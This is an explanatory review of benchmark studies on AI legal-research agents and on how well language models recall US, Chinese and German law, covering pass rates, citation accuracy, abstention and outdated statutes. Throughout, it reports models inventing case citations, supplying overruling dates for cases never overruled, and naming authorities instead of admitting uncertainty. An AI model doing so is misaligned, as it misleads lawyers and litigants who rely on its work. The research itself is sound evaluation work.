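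Many of the weaker models also cite too few authorities. The attorneys' source lists average 6.2. The eight highest-ranked models in the paper cited seven or more on average, while the bottom four cited between 4.0 and 4.7. Across all thirteen models, the order by number of authorities cited is close to the order by all-pass rate (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical orders). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring. The rubrics require particular authorities, so an agent that cites four will often lack one of them, and citing extra authorities doesn't help if they are the wrong ones.

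Agents occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to legal skill. Anthropic's content filter blocked Claude Sonnet 5's answer to the public question about refrigerated trailers, according to the notes on Drozdov and colleagues' leaderboard.

### Conflicting authorities and outdated law

Agents have the clearest difficulty with what Drozdov and colleagues call reconciliation questions, where the answer has to combine several authorities or resolve a conflict between them. The thirteen models passed 20.4% of the time on the 116 reconciliation questions and 29.9% of the time on the others, and every model did worse on reconciliation.

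Reconciliation questions have slightly fewer criteria than the others, 9.0 on average against 9.5, so their lower pass rate isn't explained by longer rubrics, which are harder to pass. Drozdov and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each feature of a question changes the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) when the other features stay the same. The pass rate is 20.4% for reconciliation questions and 29.9% for the others, which gives odds of 0.26 and 0.43, a ratio of 0.60.

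After adjustment for rubric length, the number of required sources and the area of law, this ratio rises to 0.68. The penalty is then about as large as the effect of three extra rubric criteria. It would lower the pass rate on a question that agents would otherwise pass 29.9% of the time to roughly 22% or 23%. The penalty remains after adjustment, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.96, where 1 would mean no penalty.

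Rubric length can't explain why the penalty shrank, since the reconciliation questions have shorter rubrics. The change probably comes from controlling for the number of sources or the area of law. Controlling for the number of sources may remove part of the real penalty, because the need to combine several authorities is a large part of what makes these reconciliation questions.

The detailed question types help show where the trouble lies.

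| Question type | Label | Questions | All-pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether courts agree or disagree | Reconciliation | 27 | 17.9% | 8.5–28.2% |
| Interaction of several legal regimes | Reconciliation | 71 | 21.4% | 16.0–27.2% |
| Comparison of jurisdictions | Reconciliation | 48 | 21.5% | 14.6–28.8% |
| Resolving conflicting precedent | Reconciliation | 25 | 25.6% | 14.2–37.8% |
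| How a doctrine developed over time | Still good law? | 45 | 27.2% | 18.3–36.5% |
| Whether a precedent is still valid | Still good law? | 42 | 29.0% | 20.0–38.7% |

The rate of complete answers is close to the overall average of 27.2% for questions that ask the agent to resolve a direct conflict between precedents. Rates are lowest for questions that require a survey, such as whether courts across the country agree on a point. An agent can do such a survey well and still miss one court or statute. But the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so this is only a plausible reading of the numbers.

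Agents do about as well on questions about whether a rule is still good law as on other questions, with a pass rate of 28.7%. This is surprising, because an overruled case can easily be mistaken for a valid one. One likely reason is that a single later decision or amendment often settles the matter, so the agent has only one thing to find. Asking whether a precedent survives may also prompt the agent to look for later cases. When nobody raises the point, an agent may rely on a rule that is no longer good law, as Lexis+ AI did in its answer on abortion law.

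Models also vary around this average. The leaderboard's breakdown by question type covers fourteen of the older models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48% of the questions on whether law is still valid, slightly above its overall rate. GPT-5.5 passed 31%, compared with 40% overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 10%, half its overall rate. Each figure is based on only about thirty questions, but they suggest that agents may not all handle outdated law equally well.

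### Differences between areas of law

In the paper, the average all-pass rate was 44.2% in health law, 32.2% in administrative and regulatory law and 14.9% in family law. Most other areas were in the low to mid-20% range. The best model in family law reached 24.4%.

These figures are higher for the newer models, but the pattern has changed little. The next table uses the chart on the November leaderboard, which averages the results of all 91 models on the 208 test questions. A question can belong to more than one area.

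| Area of law | Questions | Average all-pass rate | Best model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8% | 80.0% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9% | 69.7% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Criminal | 57 | 27.8% | 59.6% |
| Immigration | 11 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Family | 22 | 15.9% | 45.5% |

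The best rates make the models look somewhat better than they are. With 91 models and only 22 family-law questions, at least one model will probably score well by luck, and the top family-law score of 45.5% represents ten complete answers. No model leads in every area. Gemini 4 Carbon is first in constitutional, criminal and family law, but it answers 47% of the business questions completely, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5.

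Drozdov and colleagues don't test why family law is so hard for agents. It may be hard partly because US family law is mostly state law and leaves much to how a judge weighs the facts, so an agent has to find cases from the right state and apply them closely. Much of health and administrative law, by contrast, is in regulations that agencies publish. The paper's results by question type fit this explanation, since agents passed 31.0% of questions on interpreting a regulatory framework and 23.3% of those on applying precedent to facts.

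### Do more searching and more money help?

Drozdov and colleagues report that the number of turns, the number of tool calls and the cost did not predict accuracy across the thirteen models. (A model can call several tools in one turn.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and took the fewest turns, 11.7 per question. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns and made 112 tool calls, 86 of them web searches, and 15.5% of its answers were complete.

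Agents that made fewer tool calls did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.3 made even fewer than Opus and finished tenth and twelfth. The number of turns also depends partly on how many tool calls a model makes in each turn, which was about 2.5 for Opus and one for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Where an agent searches may matter more than how often. On average, the models ran about 27 web searches and 11 case law searches per question, while Opus ran eight or nine of each.

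Accuracy was more closely related to cost than to the number of turns. The three most expensive models in the paper were also the three most accurate. The rank correlation with all-pass rate is about 0.46 for cost and −0.11 for turns, but with only thirteen models, even 0.46 could be due to chance.

Across the whole range of models on the larger November leaderboard, those that cost more and take longer tend to score higher. The fifteen highest-scoring models had a median cost of $6.45 per question and a median time of 31 minutes. The fifteen lowest-scoring models had a median time of under five minutes and a median cost of 12 cents, counting only those whose cost the leaderboard lists.

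Among the highest-scoring models, price is a poor predictor of score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.29%, but Muse Spark cost $0.59 per question and took five minutes, while Fable cost $23.06 and took 57 minutes. Good results have also become much cheaper. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 47.1%, higher than Claude Opus 4.8, and cost $0.18 per question, about a sixteenth as much as Opus.

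Longer answers tended to score higher in the paper, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to the ability of the models that write longer answers, not to the length itself. GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words, among the shortest. When Drozdov and colleagues read the answers to the public questions, they found that much of the extra text was headings, general background and explanations of undisputed points. Still, a long answer has more chances to include a required point, and padding loses no points under these rubrics.

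None of these comparisons shows what extra effort does for a particular model. An expensive model may score well simply because it is more capable. A weak model may search for a long time because it can't find the controlling case or doesn't recognize it. Extra searching could help both models even if comparing them showed no relationship, or a negative one, between searching and score. Comparisons between successive versions of a model are also mixed. GPT-6 Astra used a fifth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower, but Claude Opus 5.5 used three times as many as Claude Opus 5 and also scored lower.

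A proper test would run one model on the same questions at different levels of effort. The leaderboard now includes a chart of this kind, with three effort settings per model. The paper compares only the two extremes, full use of the tools and none, and all thirteen models did far worse without them.

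## What models recall of case law without sources

An agent with search tools can still write from memory if it doesn't search, if its search misses the case, or if only a paid database holds the opinion. Closed-book tests measure what a model can state without sources. In these tests, models recalled famous US cases better than obscure ones, and when they could not recall a citation, they usually supplied one anyway.

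### Famous cases and obscure ones

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the trial-level district courts. They asked four models of the time fourteen kinds of question about these cases. The simplest were whether a case exists, which court decided it and what its citation is. Harder questions required a quotation from the opinion or the year a later court overruled the case. The hardest were about matters such as the central holding.

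Existing databases held the right answers for nine of the fourteen tasks. GPT-4 got 58% of these questions wrong, and Llama 2 got 88% wrong. No database held answers for the other five tasks, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and counted an error if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses any mistake a model makes the same way twice. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the holdings against Westlaw. Of the 115 that had passed the consistency test, only 42 were right.

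Models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. The test design explains some of this gap. When models had to name the court that decided a case, the question included the case's citation. The reporter in the citation is enough to identify the Supreme Court, but it leaves 94 district courts to choose from. GPT-4 also did somewhat better on Supreme Court opinions when it had to name any one case that an opinion cites, a task where the reporter doesn't help. It failed for 83% of Supreme Court opinions, 96% of appeals court opinions and 93% of district court opinions.

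Dahl and colleagues found that three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth or so of Supreme Court cases, measuring prominence by a case's position in the network of citations between cases. Errors were least common for decisions from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest. This broadly fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model learns an arbitrary fact only if the training text repeats it. Among the appeals courts, however, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

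The models also accepted false assumptions about whether a case was still good law. When Dahl and colleagues asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled, GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and Google's PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 almost always rejected the premise, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed.

### Recovering the authorities an opinion cites

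These four models are long out of date. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 later ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and many smaller open models. The benchmark has 23,646 items across five tasks, built from 1,000 US court opinions of the past decade.

| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 4,899 | List the authorities a court cited, from a short description of the dispute | 0.1–6.8 |
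| Citation completion | 4,899 | Complete a partial list of those authorities | 0.8–6.4 |
| Error detection | 5,474 | Say whether a citation is wrong and correct it | 41.1–75.6 |
| Case matching | 1,997 | Name the decision behind an anonymized set of facts | 34.6–74.0 |
| Case verification | 6,377 | Say whether a case is the right one for a principle and, if not, name the right one | 67.0–96.1 |

The first two tasks use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that appear in the opinion) and recall (the share of the opinion's citations that the model gave).

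F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an opinion cites 20 cases and a model names eight, two of which the court cited. Precision is 25%, recall is 10%, and F1 is 14.3 out of 100. No model averaged half that score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest averages on both tasks, 6.80 for retrieval and 6.35 for completion.

Larger models did only slightly better. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.82 on retrieval, compared with 1.47 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. SaulLM-54B, a model built for law and trained on legal text, also scored low, at 3.77.

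These scores measure how well a model's citations match the court's own, so they do not show that models invented more than nine in ten of the cases they named. The standard is demanding because each opinion yielded about five questions of 60 to 100 words, and Chen and colleagues graded the answer to each one against the citations of the whole opinion. In one example from New Jersey, police searched a car without a warrant, and a passenger wants to challenge the evidence. The court's list includes *Nix v. Williams* (467 U.S. 431), which concerns evidence that the police would have found lawfully anyway, an issue the question does not raise. A lawyer could answer the question well with cases the court never mentioned and still score close to zero.

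Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into four groups: invented cases, garbled citations to real cases, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that might help. Chen and colleagues do not publish counts for these groups, so the share of invented cases is unknown.

The matching rule also requires the volume, reporter and page as the court cited them. One New Hampshire list contains "135 S. Ct. 1609", which is *Rodriguez v. United States*. The same decision appears in the official reporter as 575 U.S. 348. A model that gave the official citation would have received no credit, even though it had recalled the right case.

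Chen and colleagues also limited most answers to 400 tokens, enough for perhaps 15 full citations. The limit alone can't explain the low scores, because a model that lists 15 of an opinion's 40 cited cases without a mistake still gets an F1 of about 55. But the limit may have hurt models that write out their reasoning first, which could run out of space before naming a case. That would help explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored 0.06.

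Even with these allowances, the results of the first two tasks show that models can't reconstruct a court's list of authorities from memory. They are weaker evidence of how often a model could name one sound case on a point of law, which is closer to what many users ask for.

Statutes may be easier to remember than case law because there are far fewer of them and other texts repeat their wording. The evidence comes from China, where courts rely mainly on statutes. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on all 306 Chinese national statutes, including earlier versions. One task was to locate a provision by its article, paragraph and subparagraph. The best model found the right article 58.8% of the time. Across all ten models, accuracy at the paragraph level was about a third of accuracy at the article level. When asked to recite a provision, even a strong model mixed in wording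 from other articles, made small changes that altered the legal meaning, or gave the wrong version of the law.

### Wrong answers and the instruction to abstain

A model that can't recall a citation could say so. Chen and colleagues measure how often it names something instead, with what they call the Misleading Answer Rate (MAR). They calculate it over the retrieval, completion and case-matching tasks:

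MAR = answers that score 40 or less and name a specific authority / all answers that score 40 or less

The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. The exception, GPT-5-mini, had a rate of 89.2%.

MAR is calculated only from failed answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model misleads its user overall. A model that fails on 10 questions out of 100 and names a case each time has a MAR of 100%. A model that fails on all 100 and names a case in 95 of them has a MAR of 95%, although it is far less reliable. In this test the distinction matters little for retrieval and completion, because nearly all answers to those tasks must have scored below 40.

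A bigger problem is that the label "misleading" can apply to useful answers. Suppose a model lists five authorities for an opinion that cites 20, and four of the five are on the court's list. Precision is 80%, recall is 20% and F1 is 32%, so the answer counts as misleading. The models were also instructed to act as legal research experts and list the relevant citations directly, so a high MAR partly reflects that they followed instructions.

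Chen and colleagues then repeated the two citation tasks with three small open models. They also instructed the models not to guess if uncertain of the exact citation, but to state that they could not verify it and briefly explain the legal issue.

| Model | MAR, original prompt | MAR, told to abstain | Share of answers that abstained when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
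| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The instruction made two of the three models decline to answer much more often, but it did not make any of them more accurate, and F1 stayed close to zero.

Even the two models that responded to the instruction named an authority in more than 60% of their answers, and those authorities almost never matched the court's list. The experiment also can't show whether a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the others. Testing that would require a model that can answer some of the questions correctly, and these three could answer almost none.

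The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the scores depend on the LLM judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, graded the main test, while Qwen3-32B graded the abstention test. Qwen3-14B scored 2.5 on retrieval and 6.3 on completion when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but about 0.1 on the two tasks combined when Qwen3-32B was the judge and the original prompt was used. Part of the drop may come from a stricter rule that counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, and Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures. Both judges put the model near the bottom of the scale, but the difference between their scores is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the main test, so the ranking on these two tasks deserves little trust.

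### The higher scores on checking a given citation

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking an authority than at producing one. Models scored much higher on error detection and verification, but the scoring rules account for a good part of the difference.

In error detection, the judge gives each answer up to five points, which Chen and colleagues convert to a scale of 100. A model earns two points if it claims an error where there is none, or if it finds a real error but fails to correct it. A model that called every citation wrong and never offered a valid correction would therefore score 40. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. SaulLM-54B scored 75.6, so its legal training may help it notice a wrong number.

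Verification has a different flaw. The published example describes what the Utah Supreme Court decided in *In the Matter of the Estate of Gordon Warren Womack*, then asks whether a lawyer can cite *Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority* for that principle. The right answer is to reject *Clayton* and name *Womack*, which the question has already named. A model can get this right by comparing the two names, without remembering anything about either case. That may be why Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, scored highest at 96.1, compared with 70.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

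Checking may still be easier than producing, since a wrong citation at least gives the model something to react to. But these two tasks are weak evidence for it. (The Princeton test of citation checkers gave its agents databases to search, so it measured a different skill.)

### Recognizing a decided case from its facts

Courts publish their decisions, so a model may have seen both the facts and the outcome of a real dispute in training. If a test question retells those facts, the model may recall the outcome without having to work out which law applies. An agent with search tools could look up the decision afterward and cite it, and its answer would be correct and grounded even though it came from memory.

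One item in the case-matching task shows how a model could answer from memory and mislead a lawyer. Police in North Carolina had a blood sample taken from an unconscious driver at a hospital, relying on a state statute instead of a warrant. The facts come from *State v. Romano*, in which the state's supreme court ruled for the driver in 2017. A model that recognized the case could repeat that result. But two years later, in *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court made such blood draws much easier to justify, so a lawyer who relied on *Romano* alone would give bad advice.

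The scores make it hard to tell how often models recognize cases this way. Chen and colleagues gave 100 for the right case, 60 for a related case and 40 for a wrong one, so a model that named a wrong case every time would score 40. Of the 21 models, 18 scored between 34 and 44.

Two of the three exceptions are small. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 53.4, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (41.6) and Llama-3.1-70B (36.8). Such a small model is unlikely to remember more cases than they do, especially as it recovered almost no citations in the retrieval task. A model could also score 53.4 without naming a single right case, by giving a mixture of related and wrong ones. The judge may have given credit for text that merely resembled the case.

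GPT-5-mini averaged 74.0, and naming only related cases can't raise an average above 60. If the judge's scores are right, at least 35% of GPT-5-mini's answers named the source case or something very close to it. But the same judge apparently overrated the small model, and nobody has published a check by lawyers of the judge's case-matching verdicts.

The score could also be too low, because each item ends with the question of which precedents address similar issues, not which case the facts come from. A model could recognize *Romano* and still list only the earlier decisions that a lawyer in that dispute would cite.

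*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that models could often identify the people described in Wikipedia articles after their names were removed, but even the best models struggled with anonymized Swiss court decisions. The study tested whether models could identify people, rather than whether they could recall the outcomes of cases. Identification is also probably harder in Switzerland than in the US, where published opinions usually print the parties' names next to the facts. The paper also found that model size was among the most important factors in success, so the result may not hold for today's models.

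Until better measurements exist, it is riskier to test legal research with questions based on real decisions than with questions based on invented facts, like those in Legal Research Bench.

### False citations across eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested models on drafting whole documents, where the model chooses what to cite, rather than on short questions about one case. They collected court filings that contained false citations from AI and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. One is a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees, and it lists the plaintiff's income, debts and family duties. They gave each prompt to eight models, all of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT.

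The models wrote more than 8,000 case citations, which Liu and colleagues checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases. They did not count wrong pincites, altered quotations or misrepresented holdings, so the true error rates are higher.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o version is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The comparison probably exaggerates the rise a little because it uses the lowest of several earlier rates, but the GPT-5.1 rate is more than five times the GPT-4o rate.

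Someone who files such a document mainly cares whether it contains any false citations. If each citation is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n citations is false is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 citations, that chance is about 22% at the lower rate (1 − 0.9877²⁰) and about 74% at the higher rate (1 − 0.9343²⁰).

| Share of citations that are false | 10 citations | 20 citations | 40 citations |
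|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

As with missed rubric criteria, errors probably cluster, so fewer documents contain a false citation than if errors were independent, but those that do contain more. Clustering does not change the average number of false citations per 20, which is about 0.25 at the lower rate and 1.3 at the higher. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which increases the risk that a document contains an error even if the error rate per citation does not change.

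The cause of the rise is unclear. Models after GPT-3.5 cited more obscure cases, which models remember poorly, but this alone can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105, yet had the lowest error rates.

The models also may not have written from memory, because Liu and colleagues don't state whether web search was on. An earlier version of the study lists the models under dated technical names, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13". Developers use these names to call models through OpenAI's programming interface, which doesn't search the web unless the developer turns search on. Search was therefore probably off. If so, the rates may not match what people see in the ChatGPT app, where the model can search.

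The results also don't cover the strongest models of the period. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit their conclusion to free and low-cost models, though these are the models that people without a lawyer are most likely to use.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer and stronger models with and without search. Each model was asked 950 opening questions, 250 of them on law and the rest on medicine, research papers and programming. A second model asked follow-up questions, and outside programming the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A claim counted as false if the source did not exist or did not support it. With search, the error rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

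These figures are much higher than the Princeton ones mainly because Fan and colleagues also count real sources that don't support the claim. Their figures are averages across all four fields, so the rate for law alone may differ. The automatic checker agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on whether a source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim, but that comparison used only questions about research papers.

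Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are also older than any model in the first Legal Research Bench study. That study's run without tools is the closest measurement of recall for more recent models.

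## Experiments that remove, update or corrupt the sources

If an agent takes its answer from the documents it retrieves, different documents should produce a different answer. Researchers test this by removing the documents, asking about law that changed after the model's training, or giving the model documents that are wrong or incomplete. If the answer stays the same, the model may have answered from memory, or the change may not have affected the part of the document that mattered. If the answer gets worse, the model relied at least partly on the documents.

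In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), models read a passage that cited a case and chose the holding that fitted it. To test whether the models were recalling memorized answers, the researchers replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, which changed roughly 10% of the text. The models did about as well as before, which suggests they weren't relying on the names to recall answers. But the paper calls the result "not conclusive", and a model might still have recognized the case from its facts and reasoning, which were unchanged.

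### Legal Research Bench without tools

Drozdov and colleagues ran their thirteen models a second time without any tools. The table shows the results for five of them and the average of all thirteen.

| Model | All-pass, no tools | All-pass, with tools | Weighted pass, no tools | Weighted pass, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
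| GLM-5.2 | 3.4% | 31.2% | 50.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |
| Average of thirteen | 4.7% | 27.2% | 53.2% | 78.8% |

Without tools, the all-pass rate fell by 22.5 percentage points on average, and the best model did worse than the weakest model with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 63% of the rubric points from memory. A model can earn most of the points and still rarely pass, because an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. For example, a model that meets each of nine independent requirements 63% of the time would meet all nine in fewer than 2% of answers.

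Drozdov and colleagues point out that the strongest models lost the most without tools, and infer that their advantage comes from finding and reading authorities, not from memorized law. The results only partly support this, because Opus started with 42.9% complete answers and GPT-5.4-mini with 12.6%, so Opus could fall by more percentage points. The relative declines were about equal. Without tools, Opus gave 20% as many complete answers as before, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 17% as many.

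The pattern reverses under partial credit, where Opus's lead over the average of the thirteen models was larger without tools (9.8 points) than with them (6.6 points). This may be because scores near the top of the scale leave less room for a lead, but Opus clearly recalls more law than most of its competitors.

Memory alone doesn't explain how well the models perform with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for second on partial credit without tools but finished tenth on all-pass with them. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.6. The best models seem both to know more law and to use the tools better.

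The comparison also changed more than the sources, because the models without tools had to answer in a single step while the agents could take many. A model that can't open web pages is also likely to have trouble giving valid addresses for its authorities, and one bad address fails the whole answer. The paper doesn't explain how the source check worked in the run without tools. The weighted pass rate avoids the problem of bad addresses, although some rubric criteria still require particular authorities.

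The experiment's main limitation is that it can't measure how much a model with tools still relies on memory. Opus earned 85 points with tools, and about 22 of them depended on the tools or the extra steps. It could have earned the other 63 by reading sources, by recalling the answer, or by recalling the answer and then searching for something to cite.

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) did the reverse, adding tools step by step to one model that wrote Chinese legal research reports. The score for how well the evidence supported a report rose from 0.32 without search to 0.34 with statute search and 0.49 with both statute and case search. It fell to 0.42 when the model also got web search, and the number of case citations halved from 146 to 73. A separate score for the trustworthiness of the citations fell from 0.80 to 0.74 when the model gained case search, because having more to cite gave it more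 chances to cite badly.

### Search that cannot find the answer

Removing a model's tools takes away both the documents and the ability to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of general web research, removed only the documents that supported the right answer. Six models could still search a fixed library, but it held only irrelevant or misleading documents. Each model's score was the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

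The models did worse when they searched a library that lacked the supporting documents (6.2% on average) than when they had no tools (26.1%). MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with search.

The paper attributes this to dependence on memory, with agents guessing an answer, searching for confirmation, and going wrong when they find none. The drop also shows an opposite weakness. An agent that fully trusted its memory would have kept its correct guesses, so these agents must have abandoned many of them after reading unhelpful documents. The experiment was severe because the library included documents chosen to resemble the right ones. A legal database that lacks the controlling case but holds many similar cases could pose a similar problem.

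### Questions about recent law

A model can't remember a statute passed after its training ended. Wang and Yuan (2026) used this limit in *L-MARS* to test a legal search system of the same name. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on US law whose answers depended on developments between 2024 and 2026, and checked the answers against official sources in March 2026. GPT-4o-mini answered directly, after instructions to reason step by step, or with web search results in view.

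| Area | Questions | Direct answer | Step by step | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, corporate and financial | 13 | 30.8% | 15.4% | 92.3% |
| Labor and employment | 11 | 63.6% | 18.2% | 100% |
| Technology and privacy | 9 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Immigration | 9 | 66.7% | 22.2% | 88.9% |
| Criminal, drug and state law | 8 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| All | 50 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 96.0% |

Search corrected 19 wrong answers and did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones. It helped most in tax and finance, where the questions were about dollar amounts and deadlines that had just changed. It helped least in criminal and state law, probably because the news had covered many of those changes before the model's training ended.

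The low score for step-by-step reasoning is more surprising. One question asked for the 2025 standard deduction, the amount a single taxpayer can subtract from income without listing expenses. The model recalled the 2024 figure of $14,600, added an estimate for inflation and answered $15,350. Congress had raised the amount to $15,750. Wang and Yuan call this "confident confabulation", or careful reasoning from an outdated premise. But the model also answered $15,350 when it didn't reason step by step, so the example doesn't explain why reasoning lowered the overall score. Wang and Yuan didn't test step-by-step reasoning with search results provided, a test that would show whether the reasoning or the outdated premise was at fault.

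They also gave the model 594 questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, which tests general principles of US law by applying them to invented facts. Web search raised accuracy from 55.2% to 55.9%, a gain of four questions. With a different search engine, accuracy fell to 54.4%.

A tax threshold is a single fact that a model can copy once it finds the right page. But a bar exam question usually depends on a long-established rule and on whether an exception fits the facts, and no web page discusses those particular facts. Wang and Yuan conclude that the model already has the necessary principles in memory and that search only adds noise. The model still got almost half the questions wrong, and the experiment can't show whether it misapplied rules it knew or needed an exception that the search didn't find.

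The 38-point gain on recent law is too large to be chance, even with 50 questions. But the researchers tested a small model from 2024 and selected questions because search should help with them, so the result is weak evidence of how much search adds to ordinary legal research. The multiple-choice format can also miss errors in the system's explanations. When asked about President Biden's executive order on AI, the system correctly chose the answer that President Trump had revoked it on January 20, 2025, but its explanation placed the revocation in Trump's "final week in office". That date was the first day of his new term.

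*LiveBrowseComp* used recency in the same way on general questions. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the researchers wrote them. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than they did on an older set of questions that people found about equally hard, which suggests that memory contributed a good deal to their scores on the older set.

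### Which version of the law applies

Courts generally judge a contract, a tax return or a crime under the rules in force at the time, so a researcher may need either the current version of a law or one that the legislature has since replaced. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested both cases on German statutes.

In one of their questions, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The German Civil Code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 1, 2025. A model that remembers only the old text will give the wrong answer. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The law has allowed this in certain traffic cases only since August 2017, so a model that applies the current text will give the wrong answer.

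The models answered without sources, with web search, or with statutes from a database that a program had filtered by the date in the question. The filtered database had two versions, which differed in how they chose the relevant sections. The table shows how often the models reached the right legal conclusion on questions that depended on a single provision.

| Model | Law that applies | No sources | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
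|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than the model's training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the model's training | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version, since replaced | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version, since replaced | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8–81.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version, since replaced | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2–50.4% |

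Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so a model could reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Without sources, neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question about new law. The prompt also told the models to decline when they lacked information. Without sources, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions about older law, which lowered its score but also avoided some wrong answers.

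With web search, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the new law in only 16.5% of its answers, compared with about 74% when it had the filtered statutes. One likely reason is that searching was optional, and a model may not search for an amendment that its training data didn't cover. On questions about older law, web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The other methods showed no clear difference between the two periods. Prior and colleagues think the gap arises because search engines favor current versions of statutes.

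The filtered database had an advantage that a practicing lawyer may not have, because the questions came from the same collection of statutes and each one stated its date. The result therefore mainly shows that models can use the right version of a statute when they receive it, and is weaker evidence of how easily a system will find that version. An AI model wrote the questions, although legal experts checked all 697 and kept only 312.

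Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found similar problems in Chinese law. They asked models to recite statutes as they stood in a given year between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones.

They also counted how often search agents put a date in their queries. Two groups of test questions each had more than 500 questions that mentioned a year, but existing agents wrote only between 97 and 227 dated queries. The researchers then built an agent, LegalSearch-R1, from the same small model. They trained it by rewarding correct answers and gave it a store of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions, each marked with the dates when it was in force. It wrote 502 dated queries on one group and 537 on the other. Dated queries became more frequent during training, so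 training was part of the reason, but the store may also have contributed.

In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent found on the web that China's 2021 Civil Code had changed the rule on notarized wills. It then fetched the old Inheritance Law from the store and applied it. The other systems applied the new code and reached the opposite result.

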